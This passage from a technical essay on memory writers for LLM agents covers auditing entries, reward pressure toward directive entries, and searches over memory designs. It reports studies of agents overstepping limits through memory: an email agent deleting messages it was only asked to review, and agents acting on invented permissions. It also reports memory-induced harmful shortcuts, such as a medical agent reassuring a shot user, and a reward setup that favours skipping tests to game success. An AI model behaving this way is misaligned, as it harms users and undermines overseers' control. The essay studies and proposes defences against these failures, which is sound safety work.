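3. Swap the judge. Mark the same answers with a judge from another model family, and have a person mark the cases where the two disagree. Compare the lengths of the answers too.
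4. Swap the reader and the retriever, one at a time. *ContextFact* (2026) offers a good model for this test. It paired five language models as writers with the same five as readers on LoCoMo. With one version of the system, changing the writer moved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while changing the reader moved it by 6.8 to 8.1. Raw scores from different readers therefore say little about the notes. The useful number is the trained writer's lead over the untrained one with each reader. If a lead of 8 points shrinks to 1 with every new reader, the writer has probably learned to suit the old one.
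5. Hold out whole types of question. A writer trained on single facts and totals could face questions about changes over time, corrections or requests for a summary. Keep one set for the end, because choosing between versions on the same questions gradually turns them into training material.
6. Audit a sample of entries against the source.

The last check takes the most work, but it can find false entries that no question covers. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. The software matches each entry to the most relevant turn of dialogue, and a model judges whether that turn supports the entry. If it doesn't, another model splits the entry into single facts and checks each one against the turn.

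That procedure needs one change when the memory bank's entries can be updated. No single turn supports the entry "The user has two dogs, Buddy and Scout", because the user mentioned the dogs four sessions apart. An auditor should search the whole history for each fact's source separately, then check whether a later session changed that fact. It also helps to record whether an error arose when the writer extracted the fact or when it updated the entry, a distinction Chen and colleagues built into their benchmark.

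The sample has to be fairly large, because with 200 entries from each writer, a rise in unsupported entries from 5% to 10% is only just distinguishable from chance. It also helps to check extra entries that the retriever returns often, and to report them separately from the random sample. Even a thorough accuracy audit can miss an entry that the transcript fully supports but whose wording pushes the assistant towards a particular action.

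## Testing whether entries inform later sessions or direct them

Suppose a user of a coding assistant complains in session 3 that the full test suite takes 40 minutes. The memory writer could add either of these entries:

| Entry | What the assistant can do with it later |
|---|---|
| "The user's tests run slowly." | Run only the relevant tests, start the full suite early, or ask the user |
| "Skip the tests for this user." | Skip the tests |

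The entry about slow tests informs later sessions by giving them a fact to use in their own decisions, while the order to skip the tests directs them by making the decision in advance. The order also leaves out the reason, so a later session can't tell when it stops making sense, for instance after the user buys a faster machine.

An entry is directing the reader if the reader behaves differently with it than with a neutral statement of what the user said. This test is more reliable than judging the entry by its grammar. "The user prefers not to run tests" looks like a fact, but it directs the reader about as strongly as an order not to run them, and the user never stated that preference.

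### Directives that belong in memory

Many directives are legitimate. A user who says "always ask before deleting anything" wants later sessions to obey, and losing that instruction can do harm. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an email agent's context was condensed and it lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

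Agents also learn procedures from experience, and developers often want these stored as instructions. The extraction prompts in *Ask Only When Needed* (2026) record facts and events as descriptions but turn the decisions behind a success into imperative rules. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its memory writer may store a rule only if the agent made an identifiable decision, an observed result links that decision to progress or to avoiding an error, and the rule is still useful without the details of the original task. A score alone doesn't count as evidence, so the writer couldn't store "skip the tests" just because the session scored well.

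A directive deserves suspicion if it shows any of these signs:

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't support it | The user complained about slow tests, but the entry reads "The user doesn't want tests run." |
| The user didn't authorize it | The assistant suggested skipping the tests and the user never agreed, but the entry records a decision. |
| Reviewers can't see what it does | The entry reads "Handle checks the usual way", and the reader takes this to mean skipping them. |
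| It only raises a score | More sessions finish on time, but the user gets more broken code. |

### Why reward from live sessions can favour directives

Suppose the assistant earns 1 point whenever it delivers a change before the session's time limit. If it runs the tests, it finishes on time in 80% of sessions, and the tests catch every bug. If it skips them, it always finishes on time, but 40% of its changes are broken. The reader skips the tests in 20% of sessions when it has the fact and in 95% when it has the order.

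| Entry | Measured success | Working changes delivered | Broken changes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user's tests run slowly." | 84% | 76% | 8% |
| "Skip the tests for this user." | 99% | 61% | 38% |

The order scores 15 points higher and serves the user worse. The difference in reward between the two entries is

$$\Delta R = (p_{\text{order}} - p_{\text{fact}})(r_{\text{skip}} - r_{\text{test}}) = (0.95 - 0.20)(1.0 - 0.8) = 0.15$$

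where $p$ is how often the reader skips the tests and $r$ is the average reward for skipping or running them. Training therefore favours whichever entry moves the reader more reliably towards the rewarded action. That is useful when the reward matches what the user needs, and harmful when it doesn't. With recorded sessions, the order would gain nothing.

As with the coding shortcut described earlier, a longer planning horizon can fix this case. If each broken change later incurs a penalty of $c$ points, the fact scores higher when $0.84 - 0.08c > 0.99 - 0.38c$, which simplifies to $c > 0.5$. A 1-point penalty, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per session, is large enough only if the bug surfaces within six sessions.

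The argument assumes that readers follow orders more reliably than they act on facts. *Decision Context* (2026) supports this, finding that agents follow stored directives more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) suggests the opposite for longer instructions, since its agents respected stored facts about a user's constraints but often left out steps when following a written workflow. Both findings could be right if short orders are easier to follow than long procedures, in which case short, blunt orders would earn the most reward.

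### Evidence that entries shape behaviour

Even a plain record of past work can direct an agent. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. One writes code to query health records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies network attacks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern the paper calls "experience-following".

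Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so some of that resemblance would exist without any copying. The effect of bad examples is better evidence. The team compared a fixed set of examples with three rules for adding new ones:

| Rule for adding finished tasks | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add none | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
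| Add those a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add those that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made the first two agents worse than storing nothing new, because they copied their own mistakes and then stored the copies. Deleting entries that had led to poor results raised accuracy further, to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%, when results were judged against the known answers. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the scores for driving and network attacks.

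Agents also copy habits from records of earlier tasks. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents an outdated record of an earlier task. Agents checked their results in 84% of runs when the researchers wrote a record that included a check, and in 17% when they left the check out. The figure was 30% after an earlier task that the agents had done themselves. Tests that use carefully written examples may therefore underestimate the harm that an agent's own entries do.

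### Misevolution through memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In one memory experiment, a coding agent summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. The team then gave it harmful coding requests with those strategies in its context. The agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% without the strategies, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

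Another experiment is closer to the example of the slow tests. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The strongest models took the harmful shortcut in over 60% of cases, and none did so without the memory. The researchers chose these histories to encourage the shortcut, so the figure doesn't show how often such histories arise on their own.

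A simulated service agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun, unprompted, to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. A single rewarded episode was enough to redirect later sessions, even though no weights changed in any of these memory experiments.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the longer prompt could explain such effects by replacing the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. On a set of harmful web tasks, experience from harmless tasks had raised five models' rates of unsafe behaviour by 5 to 16 percentage points, while the extra instructions raised them by at most 3. Most of the harmful entries they examined were ordinary steps for completing tasks,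 which made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse.

### Invented permissions

Besides invented entries and overreaching inferences, *MemGuard* lists three other ways a write can fail: omitting a fact, distorting it or failing to update it. In the paper, GPT-5.2 examined 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems. When a system answered a question it should have declined, GPT-5.2 traced the error to the memory write 97.7% of the time. The procedure attributes each error to the earliest stage that failed, which biases the result toward writing, but the figure is still a good reason to check entries before using them.

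An invented permission is the most dangerous kind of invented entry. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a tool, a document or the assistant. Across seven models and seven writing prompts, the models dropped 74% of the unauthorized claims, kept 8.2% with their origin intact, and stored the remaining 17.8% as if they had more authority than they did. When the team gave agents such entries directly, the agents could not tell from the text alone whether an action was permitted. They took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the equivalent permitted action in 49.4%.

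Cerruti and colleagues studied permissions that change over time. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. A later record with no authority lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the memory writer adds refreshments to the permission. Memory writers that updated structured records step by step created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests, depending on the domain. When these writers received the agent's own activity log as input, they created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in a control.

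### MemHarness: training the reader to adapt or reject

A model can also learn to judge the memory entries it retrieves instead of simply following them. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to rewrite entries before using them. Each entry comes with the situation it was learned in. The agent compares that situation with its current one, then either writes new guidance or rejects the entries and relies on its own reasoning. The researchers trained it with GRPO, rewarding the whole run for completing the task and adding a small bonus for correct format.

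| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no memory | 76.4% | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, entries used as written | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| MemHarness | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| MemHarness, rewriting switched off for the test | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| MemHarness, memory switched off for the test | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning remains when the agent runs without memory, so training improved the agent's general skill more than its use of entries. The agent's ability to reject entries is also limited. When the team slightly edited 1,000 situations so that the retrieved entry no longer applied, the share of entries the agent rejected in ALFWorld rose only from 0.6% to 6.4%, and it still passed on 37.3% of entries unchanged.

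These studies differ in what they trained:

| Study | Writer | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | No training; a filter picks finished tasks | Prompted |
| Shao and colleagues (memory experiments) | Prompted, or entries written by researchers | Prompted |
| Zhao and colleagues | Prompted | Prompted |
| *MemGuard* | Prompted | Prompted |
| Zhan and colleagues | Prompted | Prompted |
| Cerruti and colleagues | Prompted | Prompted |
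| MemHarness | Imitated 200 examples of summarizing; no direct reward for entries | Trained with reinforcement learning |

None of these studies rewarded a writer for its entries' effects in live sessions and then counted the directives in those entries. They show that entries can strongly steer a reader, which the reward argument depends on, but not that training produces such entries. The closest example involving training is MONA's loan task, in which a model learned to write summaries that passed on a forbidden attribute.

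### Four tests for a suspicious entry

The tests below work best on entries that the writer produced itself. Each reruns later sessions from the same saved state.

**Removing the entry** measures its total effect. It helps to replace it with unrelated text of the same length, as Zhao and colleagues did, and to remove any duplicates too.

**Replace it with a neutral statement of the same facts.** Someone who has seen the source but not the entry should write the replacement, so that the entry's slant doesn't carry over. Let $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_E$ be how often the reader takes the action with no entry, the neutral statement and the original entry. Then

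$$p_E - p_0 = (p_N - p_0) + (p_E - p_N)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the facts, and the second is the effect of everything the writer added to them. Suppose the assistant skips tests in 5% of runs without the facts, 20% with the facts alone, and 95% with the full entry. The facts then account for 15 percentage points and the writer's additions for 75. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on each difference is at most about 14 points.

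Cerruti and colleagues ran a strict form of this test. Agents carried out the unauthorized request in 99.0% of trials when their memory held a false permission, and in one of 390 trials when it held the correct record instead.

Entries can also be tested on a different reader. As in the earlier check on scores, an extra effect that disappears with the new reader suggests that the wording was fitted to the old one. If the effect persists, the entry may still be directing the reader, because a plain order works on almost any reader. Cerruti and colleagues found that switching between two readers changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than one point in each domain.

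Reviewers can be shown an entry and a later task, and asked to predict how often the assistant will take the action with and without the entry. If they expect "Handle checks the usual way" to change nothing, but the assistant stops running tests because of it, then they couldn't see the entry's effect by reading it. Reviewers should also make predictions for some neutral entries, to show how accurate they are in general. This test takes the most work, so it makes sense to save it for entries with a large extra effect.

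None of these tests shows whether the effect is good for the user. Finding out requires a measure that training doesn't reward, such as running the skipped tests afterwards and counting the failures.

### Remedies and what they cost

A schema that accepts only facts would block "skip the tests", but the writer could still store "the user prefers no tests". The schema would also turn the user's real instructions into descriptions, which agents follow less consistently. Structure alone doesn't keep permissions accurate. In Cerruti and colleagues' experiments, writers that updated structured records led to unauthorized actions in 27.7% of cases on average, compared with 14.9% for free text. Unlike free text, though, the structured records could be checked by software.

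The team tried several safeguards on those records. The starting figures differ because the team pooled its cases in different ways.

| Safeguard | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record only if every source it cites could grant permission | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Have the writer extract changes and let software apply them | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
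| Tell the writer to record only permissions from an approver | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history every three updates | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

Rebuilding looks best, but it needs up to three times as much input, and its benefit can vanish quickly. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% right after a late rebuild and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. The instruction to the writer backfired in cybersecurity, causing more failed writes and leaving old permissions in place.

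Provenance links, which connect an entry to its source, are more useful when they also record what the source is allowed to authorize. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify each entry's main source, then labeled the entry according to who had said it. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a safeguard that matters for a trained writer. The platform keeps the labels and the writer can't edit them, so writing "user-confirmed" in an entry doesn't give it more authority. The drawback is that an entry drawing on several sources gets only the authority of the weakest.

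An entry's links to its evidence can be misleading. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that a writer may cite only part of the evidence, so a valid entry can look unsupported until an auditor searches the rest of the earlier history. Links can also make an outdated entry look valid. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which is still traceable after someone cancels the booking.

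Asking users to review entries is the most direct way to establish that they authorized them, but it takes their time, and people who see dozens of entries will probably approve them without reading. The system could keep the list short by asking only about new directives, and it could show the sentence each one came from. Users also need to see later changes to entries they approved, since an update can turn a fact into a directive.

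Storing facts, events and procedures separately lets a reviewer go straight to the procedures. But in *MemGuard*'s ablation on questions about people's lives, separating the stores lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Choosing which stores to search for each question raised it to 74.2%, and adding links between related entries raised it further to 79.4%. The full system took almost 18 seconds to write ten entries, while MemOS, a competing system, took 0.2 seconds.

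Changing the reader's prompt takes much less effort. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and the average rate of harmful shortcuts in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

If the writer is trained on live sessions, separate stores also let the trainer reward facts and procedures differently. Entries in the fact store could be rewarded based on later results, while procedures would earn reward only from a judge's approval and take effect only if the user's own words or consent support them. The writer could still put an instruction in the fact store, so the trainer should apply the neutral-statement test mainly there. The writer would also learn fewer useful procedures by trial and error, which is a bigger loss for a coding agent than for an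 assistant that mostly needs to remember facts about its user.

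## Choosing memory prompts and architectures by multi-session scores

A developer can use later results to shape the memory writer without making them part of its reward. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for its writer, without training it on later answers or rewarding any single write. The team runs each prompt through the same twenty-session conversations and keeps the one whose memory banks support the most correct answers. One prompt tells the writer to delete whatever a new fact seems to replace. Another tells it to keep both facts unless the user says the old one no longer holds. The second prompt wins because it keeps Buddy in memory when Scout arrives.

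Selecting on multi-session scores can lengthen the planning horizon, so anyone working out the horizon of a training scheme should also look at the tests used to choose which version ships.

Choosing prompts and architectures by multi-session scores is mostly welcome when the conversations are recorded, but with live users it can go wrong in the same way as live training. If the team tries each prompt on real users for a month and keeps the one with the highest ratings, the winner may be a prompt that gets the writer to note which compliments each user enjoys. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any change to the writer's weights.

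### MemRSI: a writer that revises its own training

Language models now propose many of the candidates in such searches. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MemRSI*, have the memory writer propose changes to its own harness, meaning the software and rules around the model. The writer may change how the bank works, what the trainer scores, and how those scores update the writer. It starts as a 9-billion-parameter model that has already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning until its score stopped rising. Each round then goes like this:

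1. The software compiles a report on the writer's failures and traces wrong answers back to the entries and writes behind them.
2. The writer reads the report and proposes one change to the harness.
3. The software checks that the changed harness runs.
4. The writer trains under it for ten updates, using 640 rollouts.
5. A frozen reader uses the new writer's banks to answer 426 questions from four held-out conversations.
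6. If the score beats the previous one, the team keeps both the new writer and the new harness. Otherwise it discards both.

The search made 14 attempts and kept four:

| Change kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 85.62 |
| Credit each write by replaying the session's writes without it | 85.92 |
| Measure that credit on the final bank, not right after the session | 86.97 |
| Group credit around writes that change the bank | 87.21 |
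| Apply variance control only to writes with measured credit | 88.03 |

The second change gave the largest gain. It lengthened the planning horizon by crediting each write for answers given at the end of the conversation instead of right after the write's session. The search that picked this reward scored final memory banks.

All four changes concern credit assignment. When the team restricted the search to the memory itself, changes to the memory bank's structure lowered the score by 4.6 points. Changes to the retrieval used to compute rewards lowered it by 1.0, even though the reward had risen during the search. Better retrieval had raised the reward without improving the writer's notes.

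More training doesn't explain the improvement, since the same number of extra updates under the original harness left the score at 84.36. But the 88.03 was measured on the same questions used to decide which changes to keep. Seven test settings not used in the search give a fairer measure. On these, the four changes added 1.3 points on average, about half the gain on the selection questions. Scores rose on five settings, barely changed on LoCoMo, and fell from 84.2 to 81.6 on LongMemEval.

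### MemSkill: rewriting the instructions

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MemSkill*, search over the instructions for writing notes. Their system has a shared set of short written instructions, or skills, which initially contains insert, update, delete and do nothing. For each piece of text, a small trained network (the controller) picks several skills, and a frozen language model follows them to change the memory bank.

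Every 100 training steps, another language model, the designer, studies questions that the system keeps getting wrong and makes up to three edits to the skills. The system then scores the new set by its average reward over the last quarter of the next 100 steps. If that score doesn't beat the best earlier one, the system restores the best earlier set. A typical run has five or six rounds, so it tries at most 18 edits. One resulting skill is an instruction for the model to record dates, durations and the order of events.

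With Llama-3.3-70B on LoCoMo, the full system had a judge score of 53.8, compared with 46.5 with the original four skills and 48.4 when the controller picked skills at random. The skills also worked with a Qwen model that wasn't used in training.

MemSkill also has two horizons. It rewards the controller after the last piece of text, using a formula that can discount the reward for earlier choices. It chooses between sets of skills by the undiscounted reward, so an instruction's benefit counts in full even if it appears only at the end of a conversation.

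The selection score comes from the training questions, and the controller keeps learning throughout. A later set of skills can therefore score higher because the controller has improved, even if the edits did nothing. A lucky early score can also hide a real improvement, since later edits have to beat it.

### Searching over whole memory designs

Other searches keep the model's weights fixed and change the program around it. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (Ding, Cheshmi et al., 2026) introduces MAPE, which lets a language model rewrite everything except the final answering step. The search starts from minimal programs, including one that stores nothing. A proposer writes a new program, the software scores it on a fixed fifth of the benchmark, and a separate agent diagnoses the failures for the next attempt. Afterwards the researchers score a shortlist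 on the other four fifths, exclude programs that wouldn't scale, and report the best of the rest.

On LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1 mini, the winning program answered 87.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.8% for the best existing memory system tested. On LongMemEval, with a Qwen model, the program found by the search scored 77.0%. Plain retrieval from the raw conversation scored 66.0%, higher than any of the existing memory systems tested on that benchmark. The search repeatedly produced designs that store the original conversation alongside the extracted notes. Withholding the original text from the answering model lowered accuracy by 12.2 points on LoCoMo and 6.5 on LongMemEval.

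Some of this success is specific to the benchmark. The programs that MAPE developed on LoCoMo scored only 65.5% and 64.3% on LongMemEval, slightly below plain retrieval. The selection score also shaped the designs in ways that may not suit a real assistant. When the team added cost to the score, the LongMemEval search selected a program that makes no model calls while building the memory bank. That makes sense for a benchmark with one question per history, but an assistant that answers thousands of questions from the same bank could spread the cost of careful notes over all of them.

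*AutoMem* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searches a smaller set of memory designs for agents that research questions on the web. It has five ways to extract notes, five to store them, six to retrieve them and four to maintain them, or 600 combinations before the software removes incompatible ones. A language model proposes three combinations per round, using a diagnosis of which part caused earlier failures. Across three benchmarks and two models, the chosen designs beat the strongest existing system by 2.8 points on average. On the GAIA benchmark, the plot of the search's progress ends at 71.5%, the same as the final result, so it isn't clear how separate the search and test questions were.

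Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveMem*, search only over how the system retrieves entries and composes answers, and report a LoCoMo score 25.7% higher than the strongest competitor's. *MemCodex* (2026) changes one method in one layer of the memory at a time and keeps a change only if it passes an acceptance test.

| Search | What it changes | Score that decides | Candidates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
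| MemRSI | Harness and writer's weights | 426 questions from held-out conversations | 14 | 2.4 points over the same writer before the search |
| MemSkill | Written instructions | Recent training reward | At most about 18 edits | 7.3 points over the original instructions |
| MAPE | The whole memory program | A fifth of the benchmark, then the rest for the final choice | At least 13 in one run | 7 to 11 points over the best alternative |
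| AutoMem | A choice from 600 combinations | A search batch, then a validation batch | 15 in five rounds on GAIA | 2.8 points over the best alternative |

The gains aren't comparable, because each row has a different baseline.

### Short-sighted learners with a far-sighted outer loop

The unit tests by Krueger and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show how selection can undo a short horizon that the training itself enforces. In one of them, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

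| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next move's reward by a full point. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. The team set the factor to 0, so the agent was supposed to defect.

Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The team then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations with short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. Their own updates still didn't account for the future, but cooperators tended to have better scores when the outer loop compared agents, so it copied them more often.

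Something besides the longer view also caused cooperation, because population-based training produced it even when it compared agents after every move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the last move, so its current reward looks better. Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, apparently for the same reason, but this required a specially chosen starting point. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over the interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one move, which supports the idea that the longer view matters too.

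In the team's simulated news recommender, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Because the team built the simulation so that recommendations change users, it shows that an outer loop can speed up these shifts, but not how strong the effect is in real products.

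Their remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the game after every move, so another agent faces the consequences. Cooperation fell to nearly normal levels in the simple tests, though it still reached 20% in one setting, and swapping didn't help with the recommender. For memory, candidate designs could take turns serving each user, so that each works from memory banks the others helped to write. That would stop a design from benefiting from its own influence on the user, but it would also remove most of the credit a design gets for writing useful notes.

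It is unclear how much of this carries over to searches over memory designs. Krueger and colleagues used up to 1,000 agents and needed large populations to get the effect, whereas these searches try 10 to 20 candidates. But population-based training changes settings at random, while a language model that has read the failures can aim directly for a better long-term score. A team could check by training writers on immediate scores only, selecting among them by multi-session scores, and giving the kept and discarded writers the two-fact test described earlier. If the kept writers favour later benefits more than the discarded ones do, selection has lengthened the writers' horizon.

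### How much of a winner's lead is luck

Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good and would answer 55% of all possible questions correctly. Each answers 300 questions, so the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will on average lie 1.87 standard errors above the truth, which is 5.4 points. The team would report about 60% for a prompt that is no better than the others.

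In practice all the prompts answer the same questions, and this helps. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which prompt wins. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation $\rho$, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

| Equally good designs tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
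| 2 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 5.1 |

The shared part of the error is still in the winning score, though, and can push it in either direction.

In memory benchmarks, questions about the same conversation depend on the same memory bank, so one bad deletion can cause several wrong answers. If the 300 questions come from two conversations and the results within a conversation have a correlation of only 0.02, the standard error doubles to 5.7 points. Adding conversations then reduces this error much more than adding questions about the same ones.

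Du and colleagues saw this when they sampled ten designs at random. The design that did best on a small batch of tasks scored 63.0% on all of GAIA, while an agent with no memory scored 65.0%. Some of the four changes kept in MemRSI may also have raised the score only by luck. None raised it by more than 1.05 points, and with 426 questions and scores near 86%, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The comparisons are somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests, because each version was tested on the same questions.

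When the designs differ in true accuracy, choosing the highest scorer still favors better designs, but the measured lead overstates the true one. Suppose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and independent measurement error has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The highest scorer of 20 designs would score about 7.8 points above the average design, but its true accuracy would be only about 4 points above average.

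Scoring the winner again on conversations that weren't used in the search removes the bias that comes from picking the highest score. The new score still has sampling error, so confirming a 3-point lead over a baseline at two standard errors takes about 2,200 questions, or 1,100 if both systems answer the same questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The new conversations can serve as a test only once, because changing the prompt after seeing the score would make them part of the search. MAPE's result has a mild form of this selection bias, because the team picked the best program on the same evaluation set it reports, but an 11-point lead over 400 questions is too large to be mostly luck.

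### Compared with training by gradients

Selection gets much less information from each session. Choosing one of 20 designs supplies at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of feedback, and a decision to keep or discard one candidate supplies at most 1 bit. In MemRSI, each such decision followed a training run with 640 scored rollouts. Selection alone can therefore settle a few broad choices, such as whether to keep the original conversation, but it can't teach a writer hundreds of small habits. Searches like MAPE and MemSkill partly overcome this limit by showing the proposer the failures, which contain far more information than a score.

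Selection also gives no credit to single writes. A winning prompt may contain four good rules and one harmful one, and the score won't reveal which is which. Removing the rules one at a time can, at the cost of another round of tests. (Hy-Memory's promotion of the best bank in each window has the same limit, though it selects notes and not designs.)

But choosing prompts or architectures by their total score doesn't discount later sessions. In the earlier choice between a note worth 1 point in the next session and a note worth 3 points ten sessions from now, a discount factor of 0.8 favoured the first. A test that adds up points over eleven sessions favours whichever prompt leads the model to write the second. The total leaves out only the benefits that come after the test ends.

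An advantage of selecting prompts and architectures is that people can read them. If a winning prompt includes an instruction to mark memory entries "permanent, do not edit", a reviewer can see it and remove it. The same behavior would be much harder to find in trained weights. Ding and colleagues inspected their shortlisted programs and rejected any that made a language model reread the whole history for every question.

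### Selecting on local scores

A team that wants to avoid rewarding long-range effects can choose designs by scores that don't depend on later sessions. One way to do this is:

1. Prepare a bank for each point in a set of recorded conversations, using a system that isn't a candidate.
2. Have every candidate process one session from the same prepared bank.
3. Score the changes at once for recall within a fixed size, preservation of valid old entries, and support in the source.
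4. Average over many sessions and choose the best candidate.
5. Run the winner through whole conversations once, and use the result only to catch serious failures.

The prepared banks keep long-range effects out of the average. If each candidate carried its own bank forward, those effects would return, as they do when a trainer adds up local scores across sessions. Step 5 lets in some information about later sessions, but a single pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit.

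The main drawback of local scores, as with local rewards, is that they don't take into account which details turn out to matter. Han and colleagues object that scores for correct format or plausible content measure surface properties, not whether a note is useful later. They check each learned rubric against real answers before using it, and fall back on ordinary training when the two don't correlate. A team could check its local scores the same way on old conversations before comparing any candidates. It would then be using later results to choose the measure, but it wouldn't choose any candidate for the later results it produces.

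Local selection also misses mismatches between parts and faults that build up slowly, such as a memory bank losing a little detail with each update. Du and colleagues found that a good retriever can fail when the notes are poor, and that a good storage method can fail with the wrong retriever. A score for the writing step alone would not detect either problem.

Nobody has measured how much this choice lowers memory performance in total. Some evidence comes from MemRSI, where measuring credit at the end of the conversation instead of the end of the session added about one point. But both versions used questions about the conversation, so a score that uses no questions could lose more. As with approval rewards, the case for local selection is stronger with live users than with recorded conversations.
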